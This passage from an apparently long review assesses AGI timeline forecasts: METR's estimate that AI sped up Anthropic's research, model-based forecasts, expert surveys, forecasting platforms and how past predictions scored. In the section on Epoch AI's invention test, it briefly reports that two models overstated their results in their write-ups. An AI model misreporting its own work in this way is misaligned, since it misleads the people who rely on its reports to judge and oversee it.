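METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors contributed to the late-2025 speed-up. The role of other factors fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL late. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

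Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it had seen. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure is therefore an informed judgement that readers have to take largely on trust. The public scores support anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling.

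Anthropic's own statements also support this view but are weaker evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in mid-July. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

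### From a faster pace to 2027

An increase from 1 to 1.9 is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so on this reading AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took 1.7 as their estimate and compared it with their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

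All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
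| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's record of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from the same company over the same year, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group also used a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence within about a year. That model assumes runaway growth, so it can't show whether runaway growth will happen.

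To get the earliest date, the group left the AI Futures Model unchanged and discarded every simulation that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In the remaining simulations, AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The dates moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the two figures together imply that AI's effect grows more slowly than it typically does in simulations that match only the November figure.

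Filtering treats 1.7 as known, but a measurement that contradicts a model this strongly could also be wrong. Suppose there was a 4% chance beforehand that the true effect was at least 1.7, and that METR would report a result like this 60% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that the effect is that large would then rise to 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096), or 20%. These rates are invented, and someone who trusts METR's unpublished evidence would choose more favourable ones. But the forecast depends heavily on that trust, since the authors name METR's report as the biggest reason for their new dates.

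Lifland and colleagues also investigated why their model had missed the speed-up. They considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure. One of their leading explanations involves coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder level. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. In August, they had already seen some evidence that research taste was improving faster than expected. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

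Others had underestimated the effect too. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the rate of overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of research staff, because better research raises effective compute only through algorithmic efficiency, not through training compute. If the two normally contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute.

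Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that λ and μ are both 0.5, improving efficiency three times as fast with the same compute requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the uplift needed by now is perhaps tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about twelvefold.

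Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's result doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound, because progress can speed up while AI is taking over more research tasks even if β is larger than λ. Which of the two is larger would become clear only later, when little was left to automate and each further gain in efficiency either shortened or lengthened the next doubling.

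In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI labour explained most of the acceleration, after at first largely endorsing METR's findings. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual experiment compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even without additional help from AI.

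Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift implausible, because if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. This calculation assumes that extra staff bring diminishing returns. If quadrupling the staff only doubles their output, a sevenfold speed-up has the same effect as 49 times as many people, so about 2% of the researchers could do as much with the models as the full staff could without them.

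OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. If this speedup and the one from the extra experiment compute multiplied, progress would be almost 1.4 times as fast, close to METR's estimate when it included all developers.

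The survey probably understates AI's total contribution, because it compares new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher. OpenAI may benefit less than Anthropic, since METR found no acceleration in OpenAI's scores in 2026. But Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind recently caught up in public models, which would be surprising if the companies with the best internal AI were pulling away.

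### Inventing methods, and work outside AI research

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while a Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to come up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested this ability by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

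This was a single problem, and the two models that were fairly tested on it were not the strongest available by then. Their failure is also compatible with a large speed-up, because people can supply the ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. But the failure is harder to reconcile with the filtered simulations, in which AI typically had the research taste of a median researcher by September. For the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in early 2027, AI would have to get much better at invention within months.

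Even an AI that could do all AI research might not lead quickly to AGI. Tadepalli notes that people who expect AGI late often accept that AI could automate its own research but expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold it back. An AI company can test a new training method in days on its own computers, but the company would need access to a hospital and months of results to learn whether an AI manages a hospital well. The AI Futures Model converts skill at AI research into general ability only roughly, and METR's findings about Anthropic aren't evidence about that conversion.

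Informed people still disagree widely after METR's report. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028, a year earlier, at 35% to 65%. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not by itself refute Erdil's median, since full automation also includes all the work outside AI companies.

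## Expert judgement and the record of past forecasts

Every forecasting model depends on guesses, and informed people disagree about them. Surveys collect estimates from thousands of researchers, and forecasting platforms reward accurate predictions. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, but by late 2026 forecasters had made enough shorter-term predictions about AI to measure their accuracy.

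### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The team asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which could do every task better and more cheaply than people, would be feasible. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with the probability that HLMI would be feasible by then. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

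| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The surveys' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

The question about full automation of labour asks about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the forecast date was 69 years later for occupations than for tasks. Both questions told respondents to ignore adoption, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, although some respondents may have allowed for it anyway. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the two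 questions and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second, a larger difference than the much-discussed 13-year shift.

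A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that only 15% of invited researchers had responded, and that those unconcerned about AI risk might have ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they couldn't compare respondents' opinions with those of people who never answered.

Experts' forecasts of narrower milestones have a mixed record. Six years after the 2016 survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the survey's predictions for 32 milestones about right overall. Forecasts did much worse over the next few years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a fourth survey in 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the survey's median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium problems are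 seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that forecast.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the panel put the chance at 30% or less.

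### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, an online platform, combines its users' forecasts and scores them when the answers are known. In 2020, its median date for AGI was about 2070. In early 2026, before that year's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic, it was about 2033. Sarma and colleagues caution that the platform's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. A platform needs concrete conditions for deciding whether AGI has arrived, and meeting a narrow set of conditions is easier than doing most paid work.

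Forecasting platforms do well on questions that can be settled. A study of about one million questions on four platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). However, forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and the longest covered only a few years.

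AI systems are also starting to compete with human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of AI bots trailed Metaculus's professional forecasters by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Will more scaling be enough?

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI. If they are right, a forecaster who extends trends in compute or time horizons gets a date for something less than AGI.

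Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, argues that models that write one token at a time lack an internal model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He proposes a design that would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting tokens. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning itself can go far enough. Sarma and colleagues also describe a stronger version of the argument, in which current systems can't even invent the methods that would lead to AGI, so people would have to make the breakthrough.

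The mathematics results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that these models can't reason or plan. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a proof needs a long chain of steps, and one wrong step can ruin it. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

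Sceptics can reply that developers did more than scale up the old method. Large-scale RL was still new for language models when the AAAI published its survey, so the 76% may have been judging a narrower approach than the one behind the systems of 2026. This would defend their answer, but it would not support a late forecast for AGI, because the trends that forecasters extend already include the effects of RL.

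LeCun's point about the senses is harder to dismiss. In 2025, METR found that AI models had far shorter time horizons for using a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks. But the horizons for computer use were growing about as fast, which suggests a delay rather than a permanent limit.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that models fail on unfamiliar kinds of task and reason inconsistently over several steps. Researchers disagree about whether more scaling would fix these faults. The review cites a 2024 study as evidence of them, and that study's findings may not hold for the models of late 2026.

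The claim about invention also remains open. Toby Ord finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Solving a famous problem that people have already stated doesn't require either ability. Models also did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. The forecasts included Todd's own, which were more optimistic than most on both benchmarks below.

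| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
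| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions, but they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

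AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher on prominent forecasters. By September 2026, it had settled five public claims and graded only one a hit, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by then. The ledger counts a claim that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as mild optimism. The ledger also selects the most highly publicized claims, and five are too few to establish a success rate.

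Even mild optimism could make an AGI forecast several years too early. If something expected within six months can take up to 18 months, AGI that a company leader expects within two years might take up to six years, although nobody knows whether delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast.

Forecasts from an earlier tournament are easier to compare, because all participants gave probabilities for the same questions. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions with known answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal, which it did in July 2025, and experts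 8.6%.

These four results came from the same wave of progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent surprises. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide, so the superforecasters weren't sceptical of every new technology.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with unusually detailed predictions, in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to it. If a change predicted to take six months took nine, for example, the pace would be 67%.

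Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. The scenario expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly beat the prediction, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

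The grade depends on the choice of baseline and averaging method. Time horizons moved at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error. The 65% comes from averaging categories of predictions, the method Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred, while averaging individual predictions gives 75%.

At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to December 2028. According to Lifland and colleagues, by November 2026 METR's estimate implied that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their own forecasting model had given that much acceleration less than a 4% chance. A scenario can therefore overestimate the pace of benchmark progress while underestimating how soon AI speeds up research, the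 feedback loop most important to the scenario.

### Do trends beat judgement?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result is therefore weaker evidence about AI, where trends have changed speed.

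Todd's errors show how judgement can make a forecast less accurate than the trend alone. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new trend. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, while a forecaster who adds two points every six months would expect 10%.

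Even so, a forecaster extending a trend has to choose which stretch of data to use. The seven-month and four-month doubling times for METR's time horizon both came from measurements, and choosing between them required a view about why progress had sped up. Cotra's biological anchors forecast also used trends, and it failed mainly because its trend in algorithmic efficiency came from the wrong kind of model.

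Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that informed forecasters can do well a year ahead. It compares the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents, mostly early in their careers, for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
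| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. Many respondents assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Correcting an outdated starting figure in the survey would have removed only part of the error.

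### From benchmarks to AGI

A good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't show whose date for AGI to trust. In the same survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's date. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence of how close it is than Lifland does.

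Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In 2030, the organisers will settle one AGI question by checking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI tests are a reason to give their 1% less weight, but don't show what the right figure is.

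Sarma and colleagues find wider weaknesses in the field. No forecast of AGI has ever been scored, because AGI is a single event that hasn't happened. They cite a study of 95 older predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts were much like those of non-experts and like earlier forecasts that had failed. Benchmarks also saturate quickly. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which the test could hardly separate the best models. FrontierMath has reached the same stage, with scores above 90%.

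Lack of independence is another problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. Few groups build forecasting models, and hardly anyone has tried to reproduce their results.

Surveys, markets and compute models have all generally moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues find the trend more convincing because of this agreement. But these methods share much of their evidence. Several models use METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's data on compute, Kwa took part of a key range from other people's models, and Metaculus users can read all of this work. If METR's tasks overstate progress on real work, many forecasts will be too early for the same reason. Companies that expect AGI soon also invest heavily, and observers then treat the investment as further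 evidence that AGI is near.

### A change of mind in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long thought that AI was becoming impressive faster than it was becoming useful. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Others had also changed their minds, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

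AI's progress in mathematics strongly influenced Patel. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. They won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium problem in 2026. Patel also cites METR's report and the companies' own data. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over the summer.

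Patel accepts Ord's point that AI mostly solves problems that people have posed, but argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, while an AI company mainly wants a method that trains better models, even if nobody understands why it works. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. Researchers had most of the ideas behind it before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks they could have combined them two years earlier. An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might find many such improvements.

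The comparison is weakest for testing ideas. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but a company may need a large training run to learn whether a new method works at scale. The internal figures measure how much companies use AI, and an increase in use may not bring an equal increase in useful results. METR's estimate is better evidence because it concerns the rate of progress itself. None of this evidence comes from fields such as medicine or construction, which Patel's forecast also covers.
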